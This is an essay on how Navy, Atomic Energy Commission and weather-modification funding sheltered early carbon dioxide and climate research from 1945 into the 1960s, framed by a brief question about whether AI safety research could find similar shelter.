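# Military and weather-forecasting funding of early climate science, and whether AI safety research could be sheltered the same way

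## What was climate science in 1945, and who paid for it?

Between 1945 and the late 1970s, scientists in the United States did much of the research that later established global warming, but for most of those years almost nobody was paying them to study it. Their funders had other aims. The Navy wanted to find enemy submarines and hide its own. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the US agency for nuclear weapons and nuclear power from 1946 to 1975, wanted to know where fallout went. Weather services wanted better forecasts, and some officials hoped to make rain on demand. Later, a space-agency institute meant for the study of other planets also provided funding.

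Patronage is historians' term for steady funding of researchers by a body that has its own purposes. A host mission is the purpose for which an agency or company gets its money, such as anti-submarine warfare, and under which other research can also be done. Research on a long-term risk has shelter when it gets support because it overlaps with a host mission, rather than because anyone funds work on the risk itself. Climate research had shelter for decades. AI safety research, which tries to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, might find similar shelter in the defense and commercial programs that now spend heavily on AI. Whether it could depends a good deal on how shelter worked for climate research, of which there was very little in 1945.

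### The greenhouse effect and two objections

Sunlight mostly passes through the air and warms the ground. The ground sends the energy back up as infrared radiation, and water vapor and carbon dioxide absorb much of it. The warmed air then radiates some of that heat back down. *CO2, the greenhouse effect and global warming* (Anderson, Hawkins and Jones, 2016) puts the Earth's average surface temperature at 14 °C with this effect and at about −21 °C without it.

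Physicists had known the outline of the greenhouse effect since 1859, when John Tyndall identified the heat-absorbing gases in his laboratory. In 1896 the Swedish scientist Svante Arrhenius calculated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the Earth by 5 or 6 °C. He was trying to explain the ice ages and mentioned coal only in passing. He estimated that at the 1896 rate of burning, a doubling would take about three thousand years, and the prospect of a slightly warmer Sweden did not worry him.

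Most experts in 1945 had two main reasons for denying that extra carbon dioxide could affect the climate. *The Carbon Dioxide Greenhouse Effect* (2026), from the American Institute of Physics, gives the history of both.

One was the sea, which holds about fifty times as much carbon as the air, so it seemed obvious that it would take up whatever the chimneys put out. Arrhenius's colleague Arvid Högbom had calculated that the oceans would absorb five-sixths of any added gas. As late as 1948 a respected expert wrote that the self-regulating carbon cycle "can cope with the present influx of carbon of fossil origin". Högbom's fraction is roughly right, but only over many thousands of years. Only the surface layer of the ocean touches the air, and the deep water takes something like a thousand years to turn over, so gas that people release quickly builds up in the meantime. Nobody knew the turnover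 rate in 1945.

The other reason was water vapor. On the crude instruments of the time, carbon dioxide appeared to absorb infrared radiation in the same bands of the spectrum as water vapor, and the air contains far more water vapor. Adding carbon dioxide therefore seemed unlikely to block much more radiation. An experiment reported by the Swedish physicist Knut Ångström in 1900 pointed the same way. His assistant, a Herr Koch, sent infrared radiation through a tube of carbon dioxide and then reduced the amount of gas by a third. The absorption fell by no more than 0.4%. Ångström concluded that a small amount of the gas already blocked nearly all the radiation it could.

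This became the textbook view. In 1929 the British meteorologist George Simpson wrote that it was "now generally accepted" that variations in carbon dioxide had no appreciable effect on climate (quoted in Fleming, *The Carbon Dioxide Theory of Climate Change*). The same view appeared in the US Department of Agriculture's 1941 yearbook and the 1951 *Compendium of Meteorology*. A Weather Bureau publication called the overlap with water vapor a "fatal blow" to the theory.

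Koch's measurement was slightly off (a modern calculation gives a fall of about 1%), but the bigger mistake was treating the atmosphere as a single slab of gas in a tube. It behaves more like a stack of layers. Each layer absorbs infrared radiation from below and emits it again, until the radiation reaches air thin enough to let it escape into space. The heat the planet loses depends on the temperature at that height. Adding carbon dioxide raises the level from which radiation escapes to where the air is colder and radiates less. The Earth then loses less heat than the sun supplies, and it warms until the two balance again. This happens even if the lower air is already opaque to infrared. Water vapor has little effect at that height because the upper air is very dry.

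Arrhenius had made several of these points in a long reply to Ångström, which other scientists seem not to have noticed or understood. Something similar happened to E. O. Hulburt, a physicist at the US Naval Research Laboratory. In 1931 he calculated that doubling or halving carbon dioxide would change the surface temperature by about 4 °C, but he published in the *Physical Review*, which few meteorologists read. Although Hulburt worked for the Navy, his defense of the theory did not help it gain acceptance.

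### An engineer's spare time

The one persistent advocate was Guy Stewart Callendar, an English steam engineer. According to the World Economic Forum's *The Callendar effect* (2022), he did his climate work on his own time. In his paid work, he did armament research for the British Ministry of Supply during the war and more war-related research afterwards at a secret facility called Langhurst.

In *The artificial production of carbon dioxide and its influence on temperature*, Callendar (1938) estimated that people had added about 150,000 million tons of carbon dioxide to the air in half a century by burning fuel, and that about three-quarters of it was still there. He calculated that the gas was warming the world by 0.003 °C a year. According to Anderson and colleagues, he looked for this warming in monthly records from 147 weather stations, adjusting for their uneven spread over the globe,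 and found that the land had warmed by about 0.3 °C since 1880. Using only the old carbon dioxide measurements he thought came from clean air, he found a rise of 6% between 1880 and 1935. (Fleming gives the rise as 10% since 1900.) He attributed about half of the warming to the gas.

He had answers to both standard objections. One was that the sea would absorb the extra carbon dioxide. He argued that its surface waters would soon saturate and that the depths would take thousands of years to come into contact with the air. The other was that water vapor already absorbed the same radiation. He pieced together scattered observations to argue that the absorption bands of water vapor and carbon dioxide did not fully overlap, and he understood that the height at which absorption happened mattered.

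Few meteorologists believed him, and their doubts were mostly fair. The old carbon dioxide measurements were unreliable, since a change of wind could bring in smoke from a nearby factory. Callendar had calculated how radiation moves heat through the air but left out convection, the rising of warm air, which also moves a great deal of heat. He admitted that nobody could yet say what clouds would do. He also appears to have been wrong about the warming he had found. Archer (2011), in *The Sky is Rising!*, a commentary on the 1938 paper, says that the human influence on temperature probably did not rise above natural variation until the 1970s. Callendar's carbon dioxide values were much better, and come very close to those that scientists later measured in air trapped in ice. He underestimated future warming because he assumed that emissions would stay constant. He expected 0.16 °C of warming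 by the end of the century, and the world warmed by about 0.6 °C.

The paper's discussion of the carbon cycle was its most original part but also its least detailed. When a reviewer asked for more, Callendar replied that his notes on the subject were eight times as long as the rest of the paper and that he had no room for them. It is hard to know whether he would have got them into print if he had held a research post.

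### Climatology as bookkeeping

In the first half of the twentieth century, it would have been hard to find an institution that spent any money specifically on climate change research, according to the American Institute of Physics in *Government* (2026). Most people who did such research were professors whose universities paid them mainly to teach.

Climatologists in 1945 compiled regional averages and extremes, such as the usual rainfall or the probable size of the worst flood in a hundred years. Farmers used these figures to plan crops, and engineers used them to design dams. A dam built to hold back the hundred-year flood is safe only if the next century's floods resemble those of the last, so this work depended on a stable climate. Textbooks defined climate as the long-term average of the weather. The American Institute of Physics' *Climate Science as a Profession* (2025) says that to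 many climatologists, climate change seemed "a contradiction in terms". A shortage of money alone therefore doesn't explain the neglect of carbon dioxide.

The war gave climatologists new customers. Jacobs (1947), who had run the special studies group of the Army Air Forces Weather Service, called the prewar period "an age of climatography" in *Wartime Developments in Applied Climatology*, because his colleagues had only mapped the mean values of one or two quantities. Military planners had to make decisions months ahead, too early for any forecast, so they needed to know what weather a place was likely to have. At first they used the averages badly, specifying fuels and clothing from the mean temperatures of a few scattered stations and laying out runways using charts too coarse to show the local wind. The Weather Service had issued at least 1,500 climate reports by the end of the war. Yet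 Jacobs was clear that the armed forces wanted to know how the weather would affect an operation and had no real need for climatological information as such. Meeting that need did not require asking whether the climate was changing.

Climatology at the Weather Bureau, the civilian forecasting service, did not improve after the war. In 1953 the Advisory Committee on Weather Services, made up of eight meteorologists, reviewed the Bureau for the Department of Commerce. *Weather Is the Nation's Business* (1953), the committee's report, described the "slow, almost lingering, death of real climatology" there. The work had become "exclusively a data collecting and tabulation business". According to the report, the Bureau had done practically no scientific work in ten or fifteen years on the larger problems, including water supplies and climatic changes. The climatology division had no chief of its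 own, since the Bureau's head of administration also held that post.

The committee also found that the Bureau kept its weather records in Asheville, North Carolina, on about 200 million punched cards, and that other agencies, chiefly the Air Force and the Navy, paid for most of the staff and equipment. The staff therefore did those agencies' work and had little time for the Bureau's own projects. The Bureau could not afford to make up the difference. The United States spent about 18 cents per person on its civilian weather service, compared with 50 cents in Canada. The Bureau had asked for $42 million for 1954, roughly $14 million more than the year before, partly to prepare a national climate atlas, but the committee found that the estimates for 1955 were falling again.

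Six of the eight members worked for airlines, utilities and other private employers, and they wanted the Bureau to leave specialized forecasting to private firms, so I discount some of their criticism. I see less reason to discount what they wrote about climatology, for which they wanted more money and better people.

The Bureau appointed a new climatology chief, Helmut Landsberg, who raised morale and enlarged the group, but reviewers in 1957 still complained that climatologists there mostly performed a "mere housekeeping function". *Modelling and the Nation* describes the climatologists of Britain's Meteorological Office before the 1940s in similar terms, as "data-gatherers and book-keepers" who relied on about 5,000 amateur observers.

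### Why officers wanted to know about sea and air

The new money went elsewhere. In 1946 the Navy set up the Office of Naval Research (ONR), which paid for much basic science in universities, and the other services soon followed. Some of their reasons applied to any science. Radar and the atomic bomb had come out of research that few officers would have thought to order, so nobody could be sure which research would matter next. A country with many scientists on good terms with its armed forces could call on those scientists in an emergency. Famous discoveries also brought prestige in the contest with Communism.

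The military had a more specific reason to fund geophysics, the physics of the Earth, its oceans and its atmosphere. In *Cold War and Earth Sciences*, Doel (2024) traces this to the most important weapons after 1945, which were long-range aircraft, submarines and guided missiles. Crews and designers could not operate them accurately without understanding the air or water they travelled through. Military and other government funding for the earth sciences was second only to funding for physics. The Air Force had a Geophysics Research Directorate, and together the Air Force and Navy continued to employ many hundreds of meteorologists. Nuclear weapons added another reason, because someone had to track the fallout. Earth scientists could also follow the fallout to learn how the air and the oceans circulate.

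None of these patrons had much interest in warming caused by burning fuel. At a secret briefing in 1947, Pentagon officials did treat polar melting as a national security concern, because a warmer Arctic would help Soviet shipping and farming. But most people who knew of the melting thought it was a natural fluctuation, and climate change from carbon dioxide, if it ever came, seemed centuries away.

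Military and climate research overlapped on specific questions. Designers of heat-seeking missiles needed to know exactly how infrared radiation passes through air. The water-vapor objection to the carbon dioxide theory depended on the same question, and the physicist Gilbert Plass later came to the theory through such work. Naval officers who wondered about dumping radioactive waste in the deep sea needed to know how fast deep water moves. The oceanographer Roger Revelle would soon need to know this too, to work out whether the sea could absorb carbon dioxide as fast as industry emitted it.

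## How did Navy and Atomic Energy Commission money lead to the finding that carbon dioxide would build up?

Research in the mid-1950s dealt with both standard objections to the carbon dioxide theory. Roger Revelle and the chemist Hans Suess found the flaw in the argument that the sea would absorb the gas. Gilbert Plass answered the argument that water vapor already blocked the same radiation. The Navy's research office, the ONR, funded all three men, but not to study warming.

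### Bomb tests and reactor waste

Before the war, the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in California had about a dozen researchers and one ship. It relied on money from the Scripps family, whose funds ran low in the Depression. Roger Revelle turned it into a complex of modern laboratories, with long-term support from the University of California. The Office of Naval Research (ONR) was the main source of money for projects. Revelle had worked for the Navy during the war on detecting submarines by sonar, and he had kept his contacts there. In *Roger Revelle's Discovery* (2021), written for the American Institute of Physics (AIP), the historian Spencer Weart uses letters, drafts and progress reports to trace what happened next.

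In the early 1930s Revelle had been one of the world's few experts on how carbon and calcium compounds behave in seawater, but he had moved on to other things. He returned to the subject in 1946, when he led 80 scientists and aides to Bikini atoll to prepare for nuclear bomb tests. Their main job was to judge whether the explosions would cause tsunamis or destroy fisheries, but Revelle also had a few of them study the natural chemistry of the atoll's water. For the next ten years he worked on and off on papers about how carbonates dissolve in tidal pools, and he kept finding questions about carbon dioxide that he couldn't answer.

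Plans to put radioactive waste on the sea floor also gave Revelle a reason to study how fast the ocean mixes. He expected civilian reactors to produce "unbelievable quantities of radioactive substances". Then in 1954, fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test made the crew of a Japanese fishing boat ill, and people across Japan became afraid to eat Pacific fish. The AEC expanded its research on where fallout goes, and Revelle chaired a National Academy of Sciences committee on radioactive material and fisheries.

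In May 1955 the Navy and the AEC exploded a nuclear depth bomb a few thousand feet underwater. Revelle's team, on an ONR contract, found that the radioactive residue had spread in sheets about a meter thick and a hundred square kilometers in area. Water in neighboring layers hardly mixed. The team concluded that waste put into the upper layer might stay there for many years, mixing with only a fiftieth to a hundredth of the ocean's volume. The same would be true of carbon dioxide entering from the air, although AIP notes that neither the Navy nor the AEC had any interest in carbon dioxide.

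In December 1955 Revelle told a scientific meeting that "nobody knows whether it takes a hundred years or ten thousand" for the whole ocean to turn over.

### Carbon-14 in trees and seawater

Carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon, offered a way to find out. Cosmic rays continually produce it in the atmosphere, and living things take it in. Coal and oil are so old that all their carbon-14 has decayed. Burning them adds ordinary carbon to the air, which dilutes the carbon-14 already there.

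Willard Libby's group at the University of Chicago had learned to date ancient objects by measuring the carbon-14 left in them. The university and a foundation for archaeology and anthropology paid for most of this work. Libby also thanked the Air Force for a 1949 contract to develop ways of counting very weak radioactivity. The Air Force probably wanted these methods for detecting Soviet bomb tests.

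Suess left Libby's group for the US Geological Survey, where he measured carbon-14 in the annual rings of old trees. Staff of the National Park Service and the Department of Agriculture helped him collect the wood. He wanted to know how carbon moves through the atmosphere, mainly to make carbon dating more reliable. In 1955 he reported that ordinary carbon from fossil fuels had "contaminated" recent wood.

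Revelle used some of his funds to hire Suess and another Chicago scientist, Harmon Craig, to continue this work at Scripps. By the end of 1955 he and Suess were using carbon-14 to study how the sea takes up carbon dioxide. Craig made similar calculations, and so did Ernest Anderson and James Arnold. Anderson worked on AEC money at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, and he justified his trips to see Craig and Revelle by citing "their interest in the waste disposal problem". Arnold, at Princeton, had a grant from the Army's Office of Ordnance Research, although neither his proposal nor his reports suggested any connection with ordnance.

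Earlier estimates of how long a molecule of carbon dioxide stays in the air before it enters the sea ranged from 16 hours to about 1,000 years. The low figure came from an 1899 measurement on water mixed with ordinary salt, which behaves very differently from seawater. The new work narrowed the range to about 10 years according to Revelle and Suess, 4 to 10 years according to Craig, and one or two decades according to Arnold and Anderson. All of them estimated that the ocean turns over in several hundred years.

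Most people expected industrial emissions to grow slowly, so the sea seemed able to keep up. *The Sky is Rising!* judges that Callendar was ahead of Revelle and Suess on this point, as he had expected in 1938 that the sea would absorb carbon dioxide slowly. Callendar also had measurements showing that the gas was already increasing, which the new papers could not easily explain. Scientists knew so little about how much carbon forests took up that they could have adjusted that number to make the sums work, and Suess wrote that he was "not too happy about the whole thing."

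### Why seawater takes up so little

The 10-year figure is how long a molecule stays in the air before it dissolves. Molecules also leave the water, so the two flows can be large while the amount in the air stays the same. Whether extra gas builds up depends on how much more carbon the water can hold once the flows balance again.

The IPCC (2007), the United Nations panel on climate science, explains that seawater can absorb a lot of carbon dioxide because the gas is a weak acid and the sea is slightly alkaline. Most of the gas that dissolves reacts with carbonate to form bicarbonate:

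CO₂ + CO₃²⁻ + H₂O ⇌ 2 HCO₃⁻

The concentrations in Plass (1956), *The Carbon Dioxide Theory of Climatic Change*, imply that about 90% of the carbon dissolved in seawater is bicarbonate, about 10% is carbonate and less than 1% is carbon dioxide. If the water absorbs enough carbon dioxide to raise its total carbon by 1%, about a tenth of the carbonate disappears, because each molecule that reacts uses up one carbonate ion. With less carbonate and more bicarbonate, more of the carbon stays as dissolved gas, which can escape back into the air. The water can hold the extra 1% only if the air above it contains roughly 10% more carbon dioxide.

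The buffer factor, which oceanographers also call the Revelle factor, is the ratio of those two percentages:

buffer factor = percentage rise in atmospheric CO₂ ÷ percentage rise in the ocean's total dissolved carbon

With a factor of about 10, a 10% rise in atmospheric carbon dioxide raises the ocean's dissolved carbon by about 1%, with both rises measured after air and water have come back into balance.

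Plass estimated that the air held 2.33 trillion tons of carbon dioxide and that the ocean held 130 trillion tons, nearly all of it as carbonate and bicarbonate. With these totals, if the amount in the air rises by 10%, or 0.233 trillion tons, the ocean gains 1%, or 1.3 trillion tons, so the air keeps about 15% of what people added. Högbom's old estimate was similar, with the sea absorbing five-sixths and one-sixth staying in the air. The 15% figure assumes that the whole ocean has had time to mix.

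Only about the top 2% of the ocean mixes quickly with the air. That layer holds about 2.6 trillion tons of carbon dioxide, and 1% of that is 0.026 trillion tons. Until deeper water comes up, the air keeps about 90% of any added carbon dioxide.

| Water in balance with the air | Share staying in the air, no buffer effect | Share staying in the air, buffer factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole ocean | 2% | 15% |
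| Top 2% only | 47% | 90% |

These figures leave out plants and the slow movement of carbon into deep water, so the real share is lower than 90%. The National Academies calculated in 1977 that 43.6% of the carbon that industry released between 1959 and 1973 had gone into the oceans and living things. The rest, a little over half, was still in the air.

### The paragraph on different paper

Chemists had known the relevant reactions since the 1930s. According to AIP, nobody had drawn this conclusion from them because the few people who studied the subject wanted to explain the ice ages. They calculated how much carbon dioxide seawater releases when it warms and absorbs when it cools, and had no reason to calculate how much added gas it could absorb at a given temperature.

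Revelle did the calculation after he and Suess had already drafted their paper. He found that seawater needed to absorb only about a tenth as much of the gas as a simple calculation would suggest. In the archived draft, the paragraph saying this is on a different kind of paper, attached with Scotch tape. Most of the text still reflects their earlier belief that the oceans were absorbing most of the gas.

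Revelle also redrew the paper's forecast to show carbon dioxide rising but leveling off after a few centuries at no more than 40% above its starting level, because, like Callendar, he had assumed constant emissions. He then added that the increase was small but "may become significant during future decades" if fuel use kept growing exponentially (Revelle and Suess, 1957, *Carbon dioxide exchange between atmosphere and ocean*). Revelle and Suess also wrote that existing data were inadequate for predicting the increase accurately.

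The 1957 paper therefore describes the buffer effect but does not draw the conclusion that later made the paper famous. Even scientists who heard about the effect from Revelle himself were slow to accept it. Arnold described it to Anderson after a visit to Scripps, and Anderson doubted that 80% of the added gas would stay in the air, because nobody knew how much plants would absorb. Neither their paper nor Craig's made much use of the idea.

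The best-known sentence in the paper begins "Human beings are now carrying out a large scale geophysical experiment". Revelle had already used almost the same words in early 1956, in testimony to the House Appropriations Committee on a supplemental spending bill. He guessed that carbon dioxide might rise by 25% by 2000. According to the American Institute of Physics, he also told Congress in this period that the rise might bring severe climate shocks within a century, and he had come to Washington to ask for more money for geophysics in general.

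Most scientists of the time, including Revelle, understood "experiment" as a hopeful word. He had some worries about the long run, but as late as 1966 he thought the rise should arouse "more curiosity than apprehension". The paper ends by presenting the coming International Geophysical Year (IGY), the worldwide observation program of 1957–58, as a chance to collect the missing data. One historian has called the paper "basically a grant proposal", and Revelle did get some IGY money.

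Two scientists in Stockholm, Bert Bolin and Erik Eriksson, set out the argument clearly in 1959. They explained the buffering and used an ocean model in which only the top 2% mixed quickly with the air. They also assumed that industrial production would keep growing exponentially, a possibility Revelle had mentioned only once.

They also read the carbon-14 evidence differently. Revelle and Suess had taken the measurements in wood as a sign that most of the fossil carbon was already in the sea. But a fossil carbon atom in the air can swap places with a carbon atom from the sea, which leaves the air with less fossil carbon but the same total amount of carbon. In a 1970 paper, Bolin and Bischof credited the 1959 work with showing that the wood measurements were compatible with a different split between air and sea. Bolin told the National Academy of Sciences in 1959 that carbon dioxide had probably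 risen by about 8% in the past hundred years, not the usually quoted 2%. He expected a 25% increase over the 150 years ending in 2000, according to Science News' *Science Past from the issue of May 9, 1959*.

### Missile research and an evening project

Plass joined Johns Hopkins University in 1946 and became interested in his colleague John Strong's infrared experiments, which the Office of Naval Research funded as part of military research for heat-seeking missiles. The experiments measured how pressure and temperature change infrared absorption, and Plass did the theoretical work.

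Plass took up the climate problem on his own initiative. While reading widely in pure science, he came across the discredited idea that carbon dioxide had caused the ice ages, and he began studying how the gas absorbs radiation as a sideline. On sabbatical in Michigan in 1954–55, he got access to a large electronic computer, the MIDAC, and continued the research with money from the Office of Naval Research. He then moved to the Lockheed Aircraft Corporation, where he calculated how radiation travels through the atmosphere for weapons projects and wrote up his greenhouse results "in the evening". His university friends had predicted that industry would end his scientific career, but in *This Week's Citation Classic*, Plass (1981) recalled that he had much more time for research once free of teaching and committees.

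Carbon dioxide absorbs infrared radiation at thousands of separate wavelengths, or spectral lines, clustered around 15 microns (thousandths of a millimeter). Near the center of the cluster the air is already opaque, so adding carbon dioxide makes no difference there. Further out the lines are weaker and some radiation gets through, so adding carbon dioxide blocks more of it. The lines also widen as pressure increases, so the pattern changes with height. Earlier researchers had to simplify all this to calculate it by hand.

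Plass used new absorption measurements from Johns Hopkins, which W. H. Cloud had described in a progress report to the ONR. He used the MIDAC to calculate the radiation going up and down at every kilometer from the ground to 75 km, for three amounts of carbon dioxide.

Plass had two replies to the water-vapor objection. He argued that the air gets drier so quickly with height that carbon dioxide controls the radiation in this band even a short way above the ground. He also argued that the two gases' absorption lines fall at random with respect to each other, so the fraction of radiation that passes through both gases is roughly the product of the fractions that pass through each. If water vapor lets through 50% and carbon dioxide 80%, then 40% gets through, and if more carbon dioxide lowers its own fraction to 70%, only 35% does. Plass estimated that water vapor would reduce the warming by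 no more than 20%. He had also left out some carbon dioxide lines, and including them would add 10 to 20% back.

He calculated how much the Earth would have to warm to radiate the extra heat to space. In modern units, doubling carbon dioxide under a clear sky trapped an extra 8.3 watts per square meter in his calculation. He assumed that each degree of warming would send another 2.3 watts per square meter to space. Dividing 8.3 by 2.3 gives 3.6 °C of warming. With average cloud cover, the trapped heat fell to 5.8 watts per square meter and the warming to 2.5 °C.

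He acknowledged that the conversion was uncertain because nobody could calculate the 2.3-watt figure accurately without a detailed study of the water-vapor spectrum. He told readers to rescale all his temperatures when a better value became available.

Industry was releasing about 6 billion tons of carbon dioxide a year. He also forecast that if all of it stayed in the air, the concentration would rise by 30% a century and the temperature by 1.1 °C. Theories based on the sun predicted several decades of cooling, so he expected temperatures over the rest of the century to show which theory was right.

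### Errors that canceled out

Plass's estimate of 3.6 °C of warming for doubled carbon dioxide falls within the range of 2 to 4.5 °C that the IPCC gave in 2007, but partly by luck. In *The carbon dioxide theory of Gilbert Plass*, the climate scientist Gavin Schmidt (2010) compared each step of Plass's calculation with modern values. Doubling carbon dioxide traps about 4 watts per square meter, roughly half of Plass's clear-sky figure. Each watt per square meter warms the surface by about 0.3 °C if nothing else changes, while Plass's conversion implied more than 0.4 °C. With modern values, his calculation gives about 1.2 °C.

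The IPCC's figures are higher because they include feedbacks, which are effects of warming that in turn increase or reduce it. For example, warmer air holds more water vapor, which traps more heat. Plass knew that such feedbacks would probably increase the warming, but he could not calculate them. According to *The Sky is Rising!*, he held the air temperature fixed, let only the ground warm, and did not use Arrhenius's reasoning about water vapor.

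His carbon dioxide forecast was lucky too, because two of his errors worked in opposite directions. American Scientist's *Carbon Dioxide and the Climate* (2010), which reprints a popular article by Plass with modern commentaries, puts emissions in 1956 at nearly 50% more than he supposed, so his forecast was too low on that count. He also assumed that the sea and plants would take up none of the gas in the short term, which made the forecast too high. He predicted 1.1 °C of warming, not far from the twentieth century's roughly 0.7 °C, although he left out the oceans' delay in warming and the effects of other gases and pollution.

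In 1960 Lewis Kaplan, another atmospheric physicist, used newer absorption data to argue that Plass's estimate of the temperature change from halving carbon dioxide was two or three times too large. The two men exchanged sharp letters the next year. Plass complained that Kaplan had compared cloudy skies with clear ones and had ignored feedbacks, and Kaplan did not respond to the point about feedbacks. Schmidt thinks Kaplan's number was closer to modern values. But Kaplan wrongly concluded that carbon dioxide could not have played a part in the ice ages unless it had changed by roughly a factor of ten. Plass's lasting contribution was to show that water vapor does not hide the effect of carbon dioxide.

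Plass also came close to Revelle's result. In his equations for seawater, removing 7% of the carbon dioxide in the air and ocean together eventually halved the amount in the air. Some of that drop came from the cooling he assumed, but most came from the buffer effect. He used this result to explain why ice sheets advance and retreat. For industrial emissions, he argued that the ocean's slow circulation would keep the gas in the air, but he did not point out that seawater chemistry would also limit how much the surface could absorb.

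### Borrowed tools and loose budgets

Plass and Revelle both used equipment and data that other people had paid for, though Plass depended on them more. He could not have done his calculation without the new absorption measurements and an electronic computer. Revelle could have found the buffer effect in the 1930s from published tables, but the Navy and AEC work gave him repeated reasons to think about carbonates and ocean mixing, and the money to hire people who measured carbon. Much of the support was civilian. The American Institute of Physics estimates that only about half of the funding for work like Libby's was connected, even indirectly, with military needs.

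The contracts left plenty of room for side projects. Revelle, Suess and Craig all acknowledged a general ONR contract that covered many studies at Scripps. In his July 1956 progress report, Revelle mentioned the carbon dioxide work in connection with measuring how fast the ocean turns over, then reported that Craig had spent most of the spring on radioactive waste. Arnold recalled of his Army grant that if he wrote an open proposal and the Defense Department chose to pay for it without requiring him to get a security clearance, "it was fine with me".

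Scientists could move money between projects. In November 1958 the IGY funds for Charles David Keeling's measurements of carbon dioxide in the air were running out. Suess asked Revelle to give Keeling about $10,000 meant for Suess's own carbon-14 research. Suess planned to ask the AEC to support his laboratory instead, since the AEC was always willing to pay for work with radioactive isotopes. AIP's *Money for Keeling* (2024) concludes from this that the exact source of a year's funding sometimes matters less than whether senior scientists have money they can move.

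The American Institute of Physics describes the result as an answer to a question the US military "had never thought to ask". No Navy program depended on whether carbon dioxide would build up, so Revelle's sponsors had no reason to object to what he found. They also had no particular reason to pay for the next step, measuring the gas in the air for years, and Revelle went to the IGY for that funding.

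## Why did hopes of controlling the weather pay for climate research?

People who hoped to control the weather had a reason to pay for climate research, because nobody can change a region's climate on purpose without knowing what determines it. This was a better reason than the Navy and the AEC had, since they paid for work on carbon dioxide without having any use for the results. From the late 1940s to the 1970s, the US government spent heavily on weather modification (deliberate attempts to change weather or climate), and some of that money and attention reached climate researchers. A method for calculating how soot on Arctic ice would affect the climate can be adapted to carbon dioxide in the air.

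### Seeding clouds

Cloud droplets often stay liquid well below freezing, because ice needs something to form on. In 1946 Vincent Schaefer, at General Electric's research laboratory, dropped dry ice into a freezer he was using as a cloud chamber, and the moisture from his breath froze into millions of ice crystals. His colleague Bernard Vonnegut soon found that silver iodide smoke also worked. In a real cloud, such crystals should take up water from the droplets around them until they are heavy enough to fall as snow or rain.

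That November Schaefer dropped six pounds of dry ice into a cloud over the Berkshires in Massachusetts, and snow fell in streaks along a three-mile path. Irving Langmuir, the Nobel Prize-winning chemist who supervised the work, phoned the *New York Times* before the plane landed, according to Fleming (2006), in *The pathological history of weather and climate modification*. Langmuir soon talked of redirecting hurricanes and turning the Southwest into farmland.

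General Electric feared lawsuits and handed its cloud-seeding research to the military, which funded it as Project Cirrus. If Langmuir was right, a little seeding material could set off a chain reaction in clouds that released as much energy as an atomic bomb, without fallout. The prevailing winds would carry clouds seeded over Europe into the Soviet Union, and nobody would need to know who had seeded them.

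At a symposium in 1951, Langmuir said that seeding had apparently turned a hurricane off Florida westward into Georgia. Charles Hosler, a 27-year-old meteorologist, pointed out that forecasters had already predicted the turn from the surrounding winds, and that the storm's natural ice would have overwhelmed the small amount that seeding produced. Langmuir replied, in effect, that Hosler was too stupid to deserve an explanation. Hosler's first objection applies to most seeding experiments, because a cloud that rains after seeding might have rained anyway. Researchers therefore need to compare many seeded clouds with many similar unseeded ones.

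Invention & Technology's *Weather On Demand* notes that Langmuir's claims angered meteorologists, but his reputation got him hearings in Congress and the Pentagon. At one point, private cloud seeders worked over nearly a tenth of the country's land, and farmers and water districts paid them three to five million dollars a year. New York City hired one to fill its reservoirs and at first said he had succeeded. When people in the Catskills claimed more than $2 million for floods and other damage, the city commissioned a survey to show that the seeding had not worked.

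### Climatological warfare

At the end of 1945 the mathematician John von Neumann called a meeting of leading scientists in Princeton. They agreed that deliberate weather modification might be possible and could matter greatly in the next war, for example by ruining Soviet harvests with a drought. According to the American Institute of Physics' *Climate Modification Schemes*, the main difficulty was predicting how the atmosphere would respond to an intervention. Short of trying it, the only way to find out was with a computer model.

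Von Neumann was already working on computer forecasting, which led to the first climate models. He told the ONR that he wanted to predict the daily weather and to calculate the general circulation (the large-scale pattern of winds around the globe), which might someday show how to change a region's climate.

In *Can we survive technology*, published in *Fortune* magazine, von Neumann (1955) suggested that thin layers of colored matter, spread on ice or in the air above it, could melt the ice and change the local climate. He foresaw "forms of climatic warfare as yet unimagined", perhaps more dangerous than nuclear war. He also wrote that carbon dioxide from coal and oil might already have warmed the world by about one degree Fahrenheit. To someone interested in climate control, this was a sign that people could change the climate.

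General George Kenney, commander of the Strategic Air Command, said that the first nation to control precipitation would "dominate the globe". In 1953 Congress set up an Advisory Committee on Weather Control under Howard Orville, President Eisenhower's weather adviser. In a magazine article the next year, Orville described how balloons could drop seeding crystals to bog down an enemy army, and how planes could seed clouds to make them drop their rain before reaching enemy farmland. He thought full control would take decades, but he expected the research and better computers to give forecasts accurate to the minute within ten years. By that argument, the research was worth funding even if nobody ever controlled the weather.

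Fear that the Soviet Union would learn to control the weather first also helped. Henry Houghton, who chaired the meteorology department at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote in 1957, "I shudder to think of the consequences of a prior Russian discovery" (quoted in Cabinet (2001)). That year, Orville's committee recommended a research program under the National Science Foundation (NSF), the civilian agency for basic research, and Congress passed a law to that effect in 1958.

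### A weapons programmer's atmosphere

Cecil Leith wrote programs that simulated nuclear explosions at the Livermore weapons laboratory. In the late 1950s, when a ban on nuclear tests looked possible, he began to wonder whether his work had a future. He told Michael (1994), in *An Interview with Chuck Leith*, that he was also curious about von Neumann's work on simulating the atmosphere. Leith had no background in meteorology, but he knew how to simulate moving fluids and radiation. Livermore was also about to receive the LARC, a computer expected to be ten times faster than any other. Edward Teller, the laboratory's director and a leading designer of the hydrogen bomb, strongly encouraged him.

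*The Livermore Atmospheric Model (LAM)*, a short history of the project, attributes Teller's approval to his long-standing interest in weather modification. The evidence is indirect. Hamilton (2020), in *At the dawn of global climate modeling*, points out that Leith never explained Teller's interest, and that Teller had given a talk on carbon dioxide and global warming in 1957. Teller later urged one of Leith's graduate students, Michael MacCracken, to study the ice ages. Teller had become interested in Arctic ice because some people had proposed melting it with nuclear explosions, an idea he disapproved of. Weather modification was probably one of several reasons for his support.

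Leith's model was running by about the end of 1960. It calculated winds, temperature and water vapor at five heights, on a grid of points 5° apart that extended from the equator to an artificial wall at 60° north. It was probably the first model of its kind in which water evaporated, moved with the air and fell as rain.

Leith published almost nothing about it. Instead he showed films of the results, made with help from a company that worked for Hollywood studios. Scientists at the new National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) in Colorado bought their own film equipment largely because of his films.

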